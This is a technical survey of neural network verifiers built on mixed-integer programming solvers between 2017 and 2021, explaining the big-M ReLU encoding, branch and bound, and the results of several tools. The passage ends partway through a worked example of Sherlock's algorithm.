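# Neural network verifiers built on mixed-integer programming solvers: from Sherlock and MIPVerify to Venus, 2017–2021

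## The verification question and the program the solver receives

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Testing cannot prove this for a continuous set, such as all the images that differ from one photograph by a barely visible amount. A network that labels ten thousand of these images correctly may still mislabel another. Attack algorithms search for mislabelled images more effectively than random sampling, but a failed attack does not prove that there are none. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that new kinds of attack later defeated several defences that had looked sound when published.

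Between 2017 and 2021, several research groups built neural network verifiers on top of commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX. These solvers handle mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must take whole-number values. Businesses use them for decisions such as whether to build a warehouse. The research groups translated a question about a network into a MILP and left the search to the solver. The resulting tools include Sherlock, from the University of Colorado and SRI International, MIPVerify, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Venus, from Imperial College London. They differ in how they prepare the program and guide the search, but they share almost the same translation. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a paper on speeding up current verifiers, still presents that translation as the root of many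 verification algorithms.

### ReLU classifiers and two kinds of query

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, which is called its pre-activation. In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron then applies the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces a negative pre-activation with 0 and leaves a positive one unchanged. The last layer usually outputs its pre-activations directly. In a classifier, these outputs are scores, one for each label, and the network's answer is the label with the largest score.

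As Bollig (2026) remarks in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, nobody can write a formula for which arrays of pixels show a dog, and with such a formula the network would hardly be needed. One can, however, write a formula for robustness. A robustness query starts with an image that the network labels correctly and lets every pixel change by at most ε, the perturbation radius. If pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a pixel of value p may take any value q with p − ε ≤ q ≤ p + ε and 0 ≤ q ≤ 1. The question is whether any image in this range receives a different label. Such an image is called a counterexample or, in machine learning, an adversarial example.

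Networks that control machines raise a different question, such as whether a controller can ever command a throttle beyond its rated limit. Dutta, Jha and colleagues introduced Sherlock in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, which states this question as a range query. The user supplies a tolerance δ > 0 and a set of inputs described by linear inequalities. The tool must return an interval that contains every output the network can produce on that set, with each end at most δ beyond the true extreme.

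The two queries are closely related. If o is the score of the correct label minus the score of one rival, the rival can overtake the correct label exactly when the minimum of o is negative. Checking that rival therefore takes only half of a range query, the minimization. Conventions differ on ties. The program of Tjeng and colleagues searches for a rival with a strictly higher score, whereas the specification in the Venus paper, *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020), treats a tie as a failure.

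All these tools are designed to be complete. Given enough time and exact arithmetic, a complete verifier returns a proof or a counterexample for every query. An incomplete verifier instead checks a simpler set that contains every output the network can reach and some it cannot. If this set contains no forbidden outputs, the property holds. Otherwise, the network may be able to reach the forbidden outputs, or the simplification may have introduced them, so the query stays open.

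Complete verification is computationally hard in general, however the problem is encoded. Sälzer and Lange (2021) proved in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that deciding whether some permitted input leads to some specified output is NP-complete, even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. They also repaired gaps in earlier proofs of NP-completeness. Their argument shows that the difficulty lies in finding the right pattern of on and off ReLUs among as many as 2ⁿ patterns for n neurons. Once this pattern is fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time.

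### The big-M encoding

A mixed-integer program can represent that on/off choice directly, with one 0/1 variable per neuron. Write x for a neuron's pre-activation and y for its output, and suppose that x certainly lies between two known numbers l and u, with l < 0 < u. Five conditions then describe the ReLU exactly:

- y ≥ x
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)
- a ∈ {0, 1}

When a = 0, the third condition becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y = 0. Then y ≥ x gives x ≤ 0, which is when a ReLU outputs 0. The fourth condition becomes 0 ≤ x − l, which always holds because l is a lower bound on x.

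When a = 1, the fourth condition becomes y ≤ x. Combined with y ≥ x, this gives y = x, and y ≥ 0 then requires x ≥ 0. The third condition becomes y ≤ u, which again excludes nothing. At x = 0, a can be either 0 or 1, but y = 0 in both cases.

In each case, one of the two constants makes an inequality redundant. Practitioners call this a big-M encoding, after the M that textbooks use for a constant large enough to switch a constraint off. Dutta and colleagues use a single M for the whole network instead of separate l and u, and their 0/1 variable is reversed, with 1 for an inactive neuron. MIPVerify and Venus give each neuron its own pair of bounds, which they have to compute before calling the solver. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which bounds each neuron using only the bounds of the previous layer.

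The bounds sometimes make the 0/1 variable unnecessary. If u ≤ 0, the pre-activation x is never positive, so y = 0. If l ≥ 0, x is never negative, so y = x. In both cases the neuron is called stable, because its pre-activation keeps one sign over all the inputs the query allows. Only unstable neurons, with l < 0 < u, need the 0/1 variable. Stability depends on the query as well as the network, since a smaller ε narrows every interval and makes more neurons stable.

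For a robustness query, the solver receives a range for each pixel, an equation for each weighted sum and each stable neuron, and the four inequalities with their 0/1 variable for each unstable neuron. It also receives the *negation* of the desired property, namely that some rival label scores higher than the correct one. A tool can pose this for one rival at a time, or it can encode the maximum of the rival scores with a few more 0/1 variables, as Tjeng and colleagues do. Either way, a solution of the program is a counterexample, and proving that no solution exists proves robustness.

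### Relaxation and search

The 0/1 variables make such a program hard to solve, so solvers first let each of them take any value between 0 and 1 and solve the resulting linear program, called the LP relaxation. The relaxation allows every solution that the original program allows, so its minimum is equal to or lower than the true minimum, and o cannot fall below it.

For a single ReLU the relaxation has a simple shape. With a free to vary, the two upper limits u·a and x − l·(1 − a) are jointly loosest where they meet, and there they give

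y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l).

This is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, it encloses a triangle, and the true ReLU runs along the triangle's two lower edges. The triangle's other points are combinations of pre-activation and output that the neuron cannot produce. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) gives a short direct proof of the equivalence.

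When the relaxed minimum is too low to settle the question, the solver branches. As Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* explains, the solver picks a variable with a fractional value in the relaxed solution and creates two subproblems that exclude that value. For a 0/1 variable, one subproblem sets it to 0 and the other sets it to 1. The subproblems form a search tree with the original program at the root, and each node has its own linear program. If every 0/1 variable is 0 or 1 in a node's relaxed solution, that solution is feasible for the original program, and the solver keeps the best one found so far as the incumbent. It discards a node if the node's linear program has no solution or has a minimum no better than the incumbent. The lowest value among the remaining leaves is always a lower bound on the true minimum.

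A verifier often does not need the exact minimum of o. A lower bound of at least 0 at every leaf proves that o is never negative, and a single genuine solution with o < 0 disproves that claim.

### A two-input example

The network in this example, with its intervals, comes from the paper by Botoeva and colleagues. It has two inputs, x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [−1, 1], and two hidden neurons with the pre-activations

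h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x2 − x1.

Let r1 and r2 be their ReLU outputs and let o = r1 − r2. Can o be negative?

A person sees quickly that it cannot. Since x1 is never negative, h2 is never larger than h1, so r2 is never larger than r1. The solver has to get there by linear programming. From the input ranges, h1 lies in [−1, 2] and h2 in [−2, 1], and both neurons are unstable. The program is to minimise r1 − r2 subject to the input ranges, the two equations for h1 and h2, and these inequalities:

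- r1 ≥ h1, r1 ≥ 0, r1 ≤ 2·a1, r1 ≤ h1 + (1 − a1)
- r2 ≥ h2, r2 ≥ 0, r2 ≤ a2, r2 ≤ h2 + 2·(1 − a2)

with a1 and a2 in {0, 1}.

At the root, a1 and a2 may take any value from 0 to 1. To minimize o, the solver makes r1 as small as possible and r2 as large as possible. r1 can fall only to its true value, max(h1, 0), but r2 can rise to the slanted edge of its triangle, (h2 + 2)/3. At x1 = x2 = 0, both pre-activations are 0 and the real network outputs 0, but the relaxation allows r2 = 2/3 with a2 = 2/3, which gives o = −2/3. This is the relaxation's minimum because h2 ≤ h1, so the relaxed o is at least max(h1, 0) − (h1 + 2)/3, which is smallest at h1 = 0, where it equals −2/3.

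The root relaxation gives a lower bound of −2/3 on o, which is tighter than the −1 that interval arithmetic gives from r1 ≥ 0 and r2 ≤ 1. Because the bound is still negative, it leaves the question open and the solver must branch. In the relaxed solution, a2 is fractional, while a1 can be 0 without changing the result, so h2 is the natural neuron to split.

With a2 = 0, the encoding forces r2 = 0 and h2 ≤ 0, so o = r1, which is at least 0. With a2 = 1, it forces r2 = h2, so o = r1 − h2 ≥ h1 − h2 = 2·x1, which is also at least 0. Both children have the minimum 0, so the search ends after three nodes and o cannot be negative. It can equal 0, for example at x1 = x2 = 0, so the property would fail under the stricter convention about draws. A solver's rounding errors also matter most when the minimum is exactly at the threshold.

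Suppose the solver had split h1 first. Setting a1 = 0 forces r1 = 0 and h1 ≤ 0, and setting a1 = 1 forces r1 = h1 and h1 ≥ 0. The point x1 = x2 = 0 satisfies both sets of constraints, and r2 can still rise to 2/3 there in either child. If the constants l and u are unchanged, both children still give −2/3. The solver then has to split h2 in each child, so the proof takes seven nodes.

Recomputing the bounds in each child helps only in the child where h1 ≤ 0. There h2 ≤ 0 as well, so the second neuron is stable, r2 is 0, and the child closes with the minimum 0. In the child where h1 ≥ 0, the second pre-activation can still be anything from −2 (at x1 = 1, x2 = −1) to 1 (at x1 = 0, x2 = 1), and the child keeps its bound of −2/3 until the solver splits h2. The total is then five nodes. The difference between three, five and seven nodes matters little with two neurons, but in a network with hundreds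 of unstable neurons, the extra nodes from poor choices of this kind multiply down the tree.

### What loose constants cost

The encoding is correct for any l and u that enclose the pre-activation, however loosely, but tighter bounds give a tighter relaxation. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that, because solving these programs is NP-hard, speed will depend on the quality of both the encoding and the solver.

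Replacing each pair of bounds in the same network with −M and M changes the upper limit on r2 to (h2 + M)/2, where M must be at least 2 to be valid for both neurons. This limit is M/2 at x1 = x2 = 0, and the argument from h2 ≤ h1 again shows that no other point gives a lower o.

| Constants | Largest r2 the relaxation allows at x1 = x2 = 0 | Root bound on o |
|---|---|---|
| Individual bounds (h2 in [−2, 1]) | 2/3 | −2/3 |
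| M = 2 for both neurons | 1 | −1 |
| M = 100 for both neurons | 50 | −50 |

With M = 2 the linear program does no better than interval arithmetic, and with M = 100 its bound is far too loose, since r2 can never exceed 1. Splitting h2 still corrects this in three nodes, because fixing a2 makes the second neuron exact and removes the effect of M. The looser bound adds work when a query has some slack. If the query is whether o can fall below −0.9, individual bounds let the solver rule this out at the root, whereas M = 2 gives a root bound of −1 and the solver has to branch. Large networks contain many neurons that the solver would never need to split with a good relaxation but has to split when the constants are loose.

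Tjeng and colleagues measured this on a convolutional network for handwritten digits at ε = 0.1. With individual bounds l and u, the solver averaged 1.91 nodes and 0.08 seconds per image on the main program. They then replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, as in the example with M = 2. The averages rose to 1,279 nodes and 133 seconds, and 3% of the images reached the time limit.

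Even the best individual bounds l and u do not give the tightest possible relaxation, because they capture a pre-activation's range but not how it depends on the inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) illustrates this with a neuron whose pre-activation is x1 + x2 − 1.5, for inputs between 0 and 1. At the input (1, 0), the pre-activation is −0.5 and the output must be 0, but the big-M relaxation allows 0.25. This excess cannot come from averaging over other inputs, because (1, 0) is a corner of the input square. In the earlier two-input example, the tightest relaxation of each neuron separately would cap r2 at 1/2 instead of 2/3 when both inputs are 0. The root bound would rise to −1/2, but the solver would still have to branch.

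### Test images, time limits and the two bounds on adversarial error

Most of the published measurements come from two public image collections. MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges distribute as *The MNIST Database*, contains 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, including airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

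Researchers usually pose the robustness query for every test image and report the adversarial error at radius ε, which is the share of images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some change within ε. A complete verifier with unlimited time would determine this share exactly. In practice, each query has a time limit, which was 1,200 seconds in the MIPVerify experiments, and a query that exceeds it yields neither a proof nor a counterexample.

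When the solver times out on some images, it may give only lower and upper bounds on the adversarial error. The lower bound is the share of images with a known misclassification, and the upper bound is the share without a proof of robustness. The gap between them is the share of undecided images. For the digit network just mentioned, Tjeng and colleagues report 4.38% for both bounds at ε = 0.1. The error is exact because 438 of the 10,000 test images have a counterexample and the other 9,562 have a proof. For another MNIST network, with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, the bounds at the same radius are 14.36% and 30.81%. The true value may lie anywhere between them, because the solver left 1,645 images undecided.

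The same reading applies to weaker tools. An attack algorithm finds only counterexamples, so it gives only a lower bound, while an incomplete verifier that produces only proofs gives an upper bound.

A longer time limit cannot widen the gap between the lower and upper bounds on adversarial error, but it may not narrow it by much. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, a much later branch-and-bound verifier, on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons at ε = 0.026. It proved 33% of the images robust with a limit of 10 seconds, 35% with 30 seconds and 40% with 2,000 seconds. The longest limit thus lowered the upper bound from 67% to 60%. Attacks succeeded on about 10% of the images, which set the lower bound. A full MILP encoding of the same network, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image, also proved 40% robust.

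## The first encodings of 2017: reachability with Gurobi, resilience with CPLEX

In 2017 three groups, apparently working independently, encoded whole ReLU networks as mixed-integer programs and gave them to a commercial solver. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used Gurobi to check whether a network can ever produce a given output. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, used CPLEX to measure how much disturbance a classifier tolerates on any possible input. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, used CPLEX to search for the smallest change to an image that makes a network classify it as a chosen wrong digit. All three use essentially the big-M encoding, so which problems the solver could finish depended mostly on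 the question, the big-M constants and the size of the network.

### Can the network ever produce this output?

Reachability analysis comes from software verification, where it checks whether a program can enter a forbidden state. Lomuscio and Maganti applied it to neural networks. Given a network f, a set I of inputs and a set O of outputs, O is reachable from I if some x in I has f(x) in O. Both sets must be described by linear constraints. The mixed-integer program consists of the constraints for I, the big-M inequalities for every ReLU and the constraints for O. Its objective is the constant 0, so the solver only has to determine whether the constraints can all be satisfied.

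Their theorem states that O is reachable from I if and only if the program has a solution. The big-M inequalities describe each ReLU exactly, so the program's solutions are the runs of the network that lead from I into O, and anyone can check a solution by running the network.

The theorem depends on M, a single constant for the whole network, which the paper describes only as "sufficiently large". If M were smaller than some pre-activation that can occur, the inequalities would exclude real runs of the network, and "no solution" would prove nothing. Lomuscio and Maganti also added small tolerance terms between the layers to allow for floating-point rounding.

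Their main example is a controller that balances a pole hinged to a cart. At each time step it pushes the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. The network has four inputs (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and angular velocity), three hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and two outputs, which estimate the future reward of each push. The controller chooses the push with the higher estimate. In all four specifications, pushing right is the sensible action, and its estimate must exceed the other by a stated margin:

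- The cart stands still at the centre of the track and the pole leans 5° to the right. The margin is 100.
- The cart is within 0.5 of the centre and nearly still, and the pole leans 4° to 5° to the right. The margin is again 100.
- The cart is close to the left end of the track, with a speed of at most 0.2, and the pole leans 1.5° to 2° to the right. The margin is 10.
- The cart is close to the left end with a speed of up to 0.4, and the pole's angle is anywhere from 2° right to 1° left. The margin is 10.

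Gurobi found no violation of the first three specifications. The one for the motionless cart covers only one state, so a single run of the network would also have been enough to check it. Gurobi took less than a second to find a violation of the last specification, in a state where the cart is close to the left end and moving left at 0.4, with the pole almost upright. This violation proves only that the margin is below 10, but Lomuscio and Maganti report that the controller does push in the wrong direction there.

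They then tried larger networks, including controllers for other standard control problems, a classifier of Reuters news articles and part of an MNIST classifier.

| Network | Layer sizes | 0/1 variables | Time per query (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 4, 16, 16, 16, 2 | 31–42 | at most 0.04 |
| Mountain car | 2, 50, 190, 3 | 115–118 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Pendulum | 3, 32, 32, 32, 1 | 41–48 | 0.02–0.65 |
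| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 6, 64, 168, 3 | 152–192 | 0.48–47.28 |
| Reuters articles | 1000, 512, 46 | 526 | 40.30 |
| MNIST, last layers only | 4608, 128, 10 | 128 | 8.54 |

The acrobot times differ by a factor of about a hundred on a single network, so the number of neurons alone predicts the running time poorly. The control networks have fewer 0/1 variables than hidden neurons, presumably because the software had removed the variables for stable neurons.

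The experiments on the two classifiers provide little evidence about robustness proofs. For the Reuters network, Lomuscio and Maganti fixed all but 50 of the 1,000 inputs. For MNIST, they left out the convolutional part, so the solver's inputs were 4,608 intermediate values rather than pixels. In both cases, they asked for an output they already knew the network could produce. Such a query is easier than a proof because the solver can stop at the first solution.

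### Following a controller through time

A controller's action changes the state it sees next, so a query about one run of the network cannot determine whether the pole eventually falls. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) extended the encoding to this loop in a tool called NSVerify. The tool encodes each time step as constraints for the network and for the environment's response, and chains n copies of both to cover n steps. The constant M must now exceed the magnitude of every possible pre-activation, and the paper refers readers to Cheng and colleagues for how to choose it.

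The encoding must also describe the environment using linear constraints and binary variables. A pendulum's motion involves sines, which can't be expressed exactly this way, so Akintunde and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to imitate the nonlinear parts and encoded those networks too. A program for one time step had 1,214 constraints and 246 binary variables, and Gurobi solved it in about 50 milliseconds.

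In one experiment, the pendulum leans left and is already falling left, and the query was whether its leftward speed can reach 0.20 after the controller acts. NSVerify found a state in which it does, with the controller applying a slight torque in the wrong direction. (The starting angle printed for this state lies outside the range printed for the query, so one of the two is presumably a misprint.) For the mirror-image query on the right, NSVerify proved that the speed stays below 0.20. The controller therefore responds differently on the left and right, which its designers could have missed in ordinary testing.

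Solving time rose with the horizon, from 0.06 seconds for one step to between 77 and 150 seconds for eight steps, when the program contains nearly 2,000 0/1 variables. Even a proof over eight steps applies only to the imitation pendulum. It may not hold for the true equations of motion, because the paper's definition of approximation error allows an average over sample points, which does not bound the worst case.

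Akintunde and colleagues also compared NSVerify with other tools on TwinStream, a set of 81 networks. Each network contains two identical halves whose outputs cancel, leaving a positive constant. The property "the output is positive" therefore always holds, and the verifier must prove it for every network. Within two hours per network, NSVerify proved 51. Reluplex, which adds rules for ReLUs to the simplex algorithm for linear programs, proved 43, and Planet, which combines logical search with linear programming, proved 52. Another group's reimplementation of the 2017 encodings of Lomuscio and Maganti and of Cheng and colleagues proved the most, 56. On these networks, at least, a general-purpose solver performed about as well as purpose-built ones.

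Imperial College London distributes NSVerify with its successors, RNSVerify and VenMAS. RNSVerify handles recurrent networks, and VenMAS handles environments with several possible next states and, in later work, several agents. Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with NSVerify.

### How much disturbance a class tolerates

Cheng and colleagues wanted a perturbation bound that would hold for every input a classifier might receive, so that an engineer could choose sensors whose error stays below it without knowing anything else about the network. They measure a perturbation by summing the absolute changes to all components of the input, whereas the perturbation radius ε limits the change to each pixel separately. Values on the two scales are therefore not directly comparable.

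For a class m, the *maximum perturbation bound* Φₘ is the largest number such that, if the network assigns an input to m with enough confidence, no perturbation totalling less than Φₘ makes m drop too many places in the ranking of classes. The constant α sets how much confidence is enough, and k sets how many places are too many.

The constant α sets how confident the network must be in class m. Many classifiers end with a softmax function, which turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities by dividing each exp(zᵢ) by the sum of all of them. The analysis includes an input only if the probability of m is at least α times that of every other class. With α = 1, the bound could be zero, because some inputs lie exactly where classes tie and the slightest change can alter their class. Cheng and colleagues write that α = 25 restricts the analysis to inputs for which m has a probability above 0.95.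 This is right for two classes, where the lowest possible probability is 25/26, but with ten classes it can be as low as 25/34, or about 0.74.

The constant k is the number of other classes that must become at least as probable as m before a perturbation counts as defeating m. All the experiments use k = 2, so the guarantee is weaker than it may look. A perturbation below Φₘ may still make one other class more probable than m and change the network's answer. Setting k = 1 would rule this out, but the bound would be the same or smaller.

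To compute Φₘ, the solver minimises the total change over all pairs of an original and a perturbed input such that the network confidently assigns the original to m and the perturbation defeats m. Both inputs are variables, so the program contains the network twice. The exponentials in softmax would not fit into a linear program, but they turn out to be unnecessary. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is exp(zᵢ − zⱼ), since the common denominator cancels, and therefore

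pᵢ ≥ α·pⱼ exactly when zᵢ ≥ zⱼ + ln α.

The condition on the right is linear in the scores. Each rival class gets another 0/1 variable that indicates whether its score is at least m's, and these variables must add up to at least k.

Cheng and colleagues also chose the constants more carefully than Lomuscio and Maganti. They use interval arithmetic to compute a separate M for each neuron, which is the limit on both sides of zero, and drop the 0/1 variable for neurons that this shows to be stable. To get tighter values, the tool can solve a small mixed-integer program for each neuron, covering the two preceding layers. These programs are independent within a layer, so a cluster can solve them in parallel. The tool can also make CPLEX branch on neurons in early layers first, because they influence all the later ones.

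They tested these measures on single MNIST images, checking only whether a perturbation within a fixed limit could change the network's classification. The networks had 576 inputs and two or four hidden layers of 50 neurons, and CPLEX had 12 threads and one hour per query. With M = 10,000 everywhere, 8 of the 20 queries timed out. With constants from interval arithmetic, 7 timed out, and several of the others took longer than before. The two-layer bounds and the branching order together reduced the timeouts to 2, both on the network with four hidden layers.

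The improvement was limited to proofs. Of the 12 queries without a counterexample, 10 ran faster than with interval arithmetic alone, including one that dropped from 489 seconds to 38. All 6 queries with a counterexample ran slower, including one that went from 0.3 seconds to 328. CPLEX can find a counterexample early whatever the constants are, and the extra bound computations then only add time.

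To compute the bound over all inputs, Cheng and colleagues split the work into simpler programs. CPLEX first finds any input that the network confidently assigns to m, which takes only one copy of the network. It then fixes this input and computes the smallest perturbation that defeats m. The size of this perturbation is an upper limit on Φₘ, so the full search starts from this solution and looks only for smaller perturbations. They report results for a simulated robot that collects apples and avoids poison, and for a network that chooses manoeuvres in a highway simulation.

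| Network and output | Inputs | Hidden neurons | α | Φₘ | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, output 0 | 27 | 15 | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Robot, output 0 | 27 | 15 | 1.7 | 1.27 | 0.1 |
| Highway, output 0 | 30 | 70 | 4.0 | 11.35 | 422 |
| Highway, output 3 | 30 | 70 | 78.0 | 69.91 | 86 |
| Highway, output 2 | 45 | 70 | 13.5 | 7.62 | 124 |
| Highway, output 2 | 60 | 70 | 2.3 | 0.81 | 2,247 |

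There is no such bound for an MNIST network. The highway results needed 360-way parallel search, and Cheng and colleagues concede that the method sometimes relies on a high α. Each network has a largest α that any input can satisfy. Choosing a value close to it reduces the solving time because few inputs are left to check, but the guarantee then covers a smaller share of inputs.

On single-image queries for an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, adding threads to the parallel search helped up to 32 cores, but going from 32 to 64 brought no further gain. Some harder problems continued to benefit at higher core counts.

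### The nearest image of a chosen wrong digit

Fischetti and Jo took an MNIST image that the network correctly classifies as digit d and looked for the closest image that it classifies as d + 5, wrapping around after 9, so a 6 must become a 1. Distance is again the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The wrong digit's score must also be at least 20% higher than any other digit's, which takes one linear constraint per rival digit. In many of their examples, changing two or three pixels was enough. This distance does not fully measure robustness, because a smaller change may produce a different wrong digit or a narrower lead.

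Their encoding writes each pre-activation as y − s, where y is the positive part and the neuron's output, and s is the negative part. A 0/1 variable forces one of the two parts to be zero. The upper limits on y and s correspond to the constants u and −l of the encoding with individual bounds, so a neuron whose pre-activation lies between −0.1 and 2 can use a limit of 2 for y and 0.1 for s, instead of 2 for both.

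To find these limits, they go through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, they delete all other neurons in its layer and everything after it, then use CPLEX to maximise first y and then s. Limits from earlier layers make the later programs easier to solve. In the preprint, each computation is limited to five minutes, but an interrupted one still gives a valid limit because the solver keeps a proven upper limit on the maximum throughout. The results depend only on the allowed pixel range, so they can be computed once and used for every image.

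In the journal version, *Deep neural networks and mixed integer linear optimization*, Fischetti and Jo (2018) report tests on 100 images per network. They ran CPLEX on a four-core notebook with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The times below exclude the pass that tightens the variables' bounds and count a timeout as 300 seconds.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Solved without tightening | Solved with tightening | Mean time without / with (s) |
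|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 / 0.6 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | 97 | 100 | 48.2 / 7.5 |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 46 | 64 | 100 | 158.5 / 12.1 |
| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 54 | 24 | 98 | 263.0 / 43.9 |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | 7 | 67 | 290.9 / 171.1 |

The tightening pass took 4,913 seconds for the largest network. Limiting each computation to one second reduced this to 73 seconds, and CPLEX still solved 57 of the 100 images, compared with 67 after the full pass, so most of the benefit takes little computing time.

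More time also helped. When Fischetti and Jo allowed an hour per image and accepted any solution within 1% of the optimum, the solver ran out of time on the largest network for 11 images with the quick bounds and 81 without tightening. But networks with 104 and 186 hidden neurons took an hour or more.

These networks are smaller than the ones on which Cheng and colleagues decided most of their single-image queries. The machines differ, and finding an optimum is harder than answering yes or no. Fischetti and Jo also let every pixel take any value from 0 to 1, so each neuron's limits have to cover all possible images, and fewer neurons are likely to be stable than in a query that allows only small perturbations.

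### One image or every input

A robustness query around an image has one unknown input, the perturbed image, but a bound over all inputs has two, because the original is also unknown. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* that most methods therefore use one copy of the network for each input. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call such a bound a two-safety property because it relates two runs of the network, while robustness around one image constrains a single run. The cart-and-pole specifications also need only one copy, although they cover a region of states rather than the surroundings of one example.

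With two copies, n hidden neurons can require 2n 0/1 variables, and the number of possible on/off patterns rises from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ. The relaxation also becomes much weaker. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden ReLUs with the pre-activations

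h1 = x1 + 0.5·x2 and h2 = x2 − 0.5·x1,

and the output ReLU(r1 − r2), where r1 and r2 are the hidden outputs. Each input may change by up to 0.1.

Around the input (0, 0), both hidden pre-activations stay between −0.15 and 0.15. The LP relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.144 on the output, close to the true maximum of 0.125. Over all inputs, the pre-activations range from −1.5 to 1.5, so the triangles that enclose the two hidden ReLUs are ten times as wide. The output never changes by more than 0.2 in either direction, but the relaxation of the two copies allows changes from −2.85 to 1.5, an interval about eleven times as long as the true one.

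The width of the triangles has this effect because no constraints link the hidden neurons of the two copies. Even for two identical inputs, the relaxation may place a neuron at the bottom of its triangle in one copy and at the top in the other, and the difference then appears as an effect of the perturbation. Two incomplete methods address this. Wang and colleagues add variables for the difference between each neuron and its counterpart in the other copy and bound these differences directly, which reduces the interval to between −0.275 and 0.275. Fukuda and colleagues also branch on the sign of such differences.

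Exact answers over all inputs have remained possible only for very small networks. According to Wang and colleagues, exact methods could not handle more than 64 neurons in a day, while their approximate method bounded networks with over 5,000 neurons in five hours. The 70-neuron highway networks of Cheng and colleagues were thus already near the limit, even with the help of a high α. Athavale and colleagues write that verifiers for one kind of global robustness were still limited to tens of neurons before their own approximate tool. Their tool handles 500 ReLUs, whereas tools for single images handle thousands.

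A bound over all inputs also needs some version of α because some inputs always lie close to a boundary between two classes, where a small perturbation can change their class, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) explain in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*. Their tool VHAGaR, also built on a mixed-integer solver, fixes the perturbation and looks for the lowest confidence at which no input changes class. They define confidence as the top score minus the next highest, so the condition of Cheng and colleagues amounts to a confidence of at least ln α. Apart from the choice of k, Cheng and colleagues study the same trade-off in reverse, fixing α and solving for the perturbation.

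Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also point out that "all inputs" includes meaningless noise, since nobody has a formal description of the meaningful images. The input that determines the bound may be a pattern that no camera would record. Queries around test images avoid this problem, but each answer covers only inputs close to one image and guarantees nothing about new images farther away.

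## Sherlock: gradient search combined with a solver to bound a network's output

The 2017 encodings leave the entire search to the solver. Sherlock, which Dutta and colleagues built on Gurobi, does part of the search by following the network's gradient, which is much faster. A ReLU network computes a continuous function that has a gradient almost everywhere, and the gradient gives the direction in which the output rises fastest. A MILP solver doesn't use it, because the program it receives contains only linear constraints and 0/1 variables. However, following the gradient leads to a local maximum, which may not be the highest point. Sherlock therefore alternates between the two methods. It follows the gradient until the output stops rising, then uses Gurobi to check whether a higher output exists anywhere.

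Sherlock answers the range queries described in the first section. Let F be a network with one output, P the set of allowed inputs, which must be a bounded polyhedron, and δ the tolerance. Sherlock must find numbers ℓ and u such that every output on P lies between them, with ℓ at most δ below the true minimum and u at most δ above the true maximum. The minimum of F is the negative of the maximum of −F, so only the search for u needs describing. A network with several outputs needs both searches for each output.

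### The algorithm

1. Pick a random point in P and compute the network's output there.
2. Climb from this point until further steps bring almost no gain. Call the output at the final point û.
3. Set u = û + δ and ask Gurobi for any input in P whose output is at least u.
4. If Gurobi finds one, return to step 2 and climb from there. If it proves that there is none, return u.

The climb in step 2 uses the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. At any input, some ReLUs are active and the others output 0. As long as this pattern stays the same, every pre-activation is a linear function of the input, so one linear inequality per neuron describes all the inputs that share the pattern. Dutta and colleagues call this set the locally active region. Within it the network is linear and its gradient is constant, so a linear program without any 0/1 variables can find the point with the highest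 output in the part of the region that lies in P. One such step can cross the whole region, where ordinary gradient ascent might need many short ones. The point found usually lies on the region's boundary. Sherlock moves it slightly in a random direction so that the next step can start in a neighbouring region with a different gradient.

In step 3, Gurobi receives the big-M encoding with the added constraint that the output is at least u. It can stop at the first solution and doesn't have to find the maximum.

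A network with a single input shows the alternation. Let x lie between 0 and 4, and let

F(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(x − 2) − 4·ReLU(x − 3).

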